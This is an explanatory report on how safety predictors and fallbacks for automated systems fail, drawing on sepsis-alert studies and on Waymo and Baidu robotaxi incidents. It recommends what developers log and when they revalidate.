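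### When people stop heeding alarms

Hospitals have long experience with predictors that depend on a person's response. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of a widely used system for hospital records, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. At the alert threshold they examined, it flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent. The flagged stays included 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, giving a recall of 33 per cent and a precision of 12 per cent.

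Many of the correct alerts also added little. Only 183, about one in 38 of all alerts, concerned patients who had not received antibiotics in time. The study did not measure how staff reacted to alerts, so it is only indirect evidence of alarm fatigue. Still, when seven alerts in eight are false, nurses have good reason to pay less attention to them.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) also found that the model did about as well as guessing when judged only on scores from before doctors had begun tests or treatment for sepsis. The model seems to have picked up the doctors' own suspicions, much as takeover predictors can pick up a driver's foot on the brake. Staff then receive alerts about patients they are already worried about, which gives them another reason to stop reading the alerts.

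The developer can detect alarm fatigue by tracking response times and the share of alarms that people dismiss. Suppose a predictor has a recall of 90 per cent, and remote operators respond in time to 95 per cent of its correct warnings in the first month but to only 60 per cent a year later. The share of events with both a warning and a timely response falls from 86 to 54 per cent, although the predictor performs as well as before. To reduce fatigue, the developer can merge repeated alarms and have the machine handle the weakest ones by slowing down. Occasional test alarms can measure operators' attention.

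People can also respond promptly but wrongly. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was loading children with its stop arms out. The US transport accident investigators have not yet determined why the assistant answered wrongly, so the case is not evidence of fatigue. But the car had asked the right question, and one wrong answer was enough to defeat the safeguard. A designer could require a second opinion before a car moves past a bus that may be loading children.

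### When the system is confidently wrong

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) notes that a neural network can be wrong with 100 per cent confidence. An uncertainty score gives no warning of such an error. Waymo's recall reports don't mention a criticality predictor, so they can't show how well one would have worked, but they help identify the signals that might have warned of each failure.

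In the school bus cases of autumn 2025, the car had usually detected the bus and begun to yield. A collision measure would probably not have raised a warning, because the lane beside a stationary bus can be clear until a child steps into it. An uncertainty score may also have been low if the software had high confidence that the car was blocking the bus. A separate rule check would have been more promising. It would hold the car whenever a nearby school bus had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, regardless of the planner's output. The check would still depend on a camera and a detector that recognise the signals.

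The flooding cases began with a different problem, in that the car had a warning signal but responded too weakly. In April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Engadget reports that a flood swept away an unoccupied Waymo car in San Antonio, which prompted the recall. More accurate detection would have helped less than a rule that the car must stop if it cannot establish that the water is shallow.

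Waymo first responded by keeping its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding. In May, streets in Atlanta flooded before the National Weather Service had issued a flash-flood advisory. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that such alerts are only one of its inputs (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). One of the newspaper's staff was in a Waymo that got stuck three times on one trip. She said that the third time, her car took the right lane, where the water was deeper, while cars in the left lane were getting through more easily. The movement of other traffic could therefore have been a useful signal, as could the car's first failure, if it had made the software more cautious for the rest of the trip.

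Waymo's failures in freeway construction zones occurred in clusters. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A list of planned closures could have warned the cars in Phoenix, and a report from the first car in each cluster might have kept the others out.

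The 13 events occurred on three dates and may have had only two or three causes, so a developer could not count them as 13 independent tests of a predictor.

### Checking that a repair worked

All three faults seem to have recurred in some form after a repair or restriction. Waymo finished updating its cars for school buses on 17 November 2025. A week later, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cited 19 violations that the Austin school district had documented. By mid-January there had been at least 24, according to School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had occurred after the update.

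That majority does not by itself prove that the update failed. The faulty software was on the road for only about three months, while the repaired software had been in use for almost a year when the inquiry opened, so more incidents could occur after the update even if the rate had fallen sharply. Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, but citations also depend on how often somebody records a violation. A fair comparison needs the rate of violations per encounter with a loading school bus, before and after the update.

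The freeway repair was also followed by further incidents. Waymo had installed new software on all affected cars by 29 June 2026. On 11 November, California's motor vehicle department banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways after more incidents, including one in which three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. Waymo said the recent encounters on that road had caused no injuries or collisions. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that a week after the ban, the company paused its service in the city because cars had got stuck on flooded streets.

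Similar incidents may have different causes. The school bus fault in the recall was a planning error, while the Austin case in January 2026 involved a wrong answer from a person. A developer who tests a repair only on recordings of the original fault will miss other causes of the same event. Revalidation should therefore cover the event itself, using bus stops, floods and construction sites that the engineers did not use to design the repair.

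### When the fallback fails across a fleet

On the evening of 31 March 2026, 100 or more robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road in Wuhan. Police suspected a system failure. A summary by Caixin Global (2026) attributes the standstill to safety stops that the failure triggered. If so, each car may have carried out its fallback as designed, but the combined result was still dangerous.

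*More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that some cars stopped in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the cars from behind (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). One passenger saw an on-screen message saying that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came, according to The Republic. The available reports do not establish what failed or whether a predictor was involved.

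A fallback that depends on recovery crews can work well when one car stops but fail when a hundred stop at once. Suppose a company has ten crews, and each takes half an hour to recover a car. They can clear one stopped car in 30 minutes, but they need five hours to clear 100. The last cars stay in the road ten times as long, so the average stop is much more dangerous than a test with one car would suggest.

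A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 also stopped many Waymo cars, so a shared dependency can lie outside the car. Developers should list everything that could trigger the fallback in many cars at once, such as a failed server or mobile network, a map update or fog. They can then simulate each trigger across a fleet and measure how many cars stop, where, and how long recovery takes. A car that can still reach the roadside using only its own sensors and computer is much less exposed to a shared failure than one that has to stop in its lane.

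### What to log and when to revalidate

For each trip, the developer should log:

- the predicted probability throughout the trip, including periods without a warning;
- the versions of the predictor, the main system and the maps, along with the threshold;
- sensor data from before and after each warning, and from a random sample of other moments;
- every response, who or what started it, how long it took and whether anyone overruled it;
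- near misses, collisions and injuries, including those without a warning;
- exposure, such as hours in rain or encounters with school buses.

The developer should revalidate the predictor when:

- the main system, a sensor, the predictor or the fallback changes;
- the machine enters a new area, season or kind of task;
- the alarm rate leaves its expected range. If the safety case assumes one unneeded response per 100 hours, 19 or more in 1,000 hours would have less than a 1 per cent chance of occurring;
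- operators respond more slowly or dismiss more alarms;
- a serious event occurs without a warning, or after a warning that came in time;
- an event recurs after a repair;
- several machines fail or stop at the same time.
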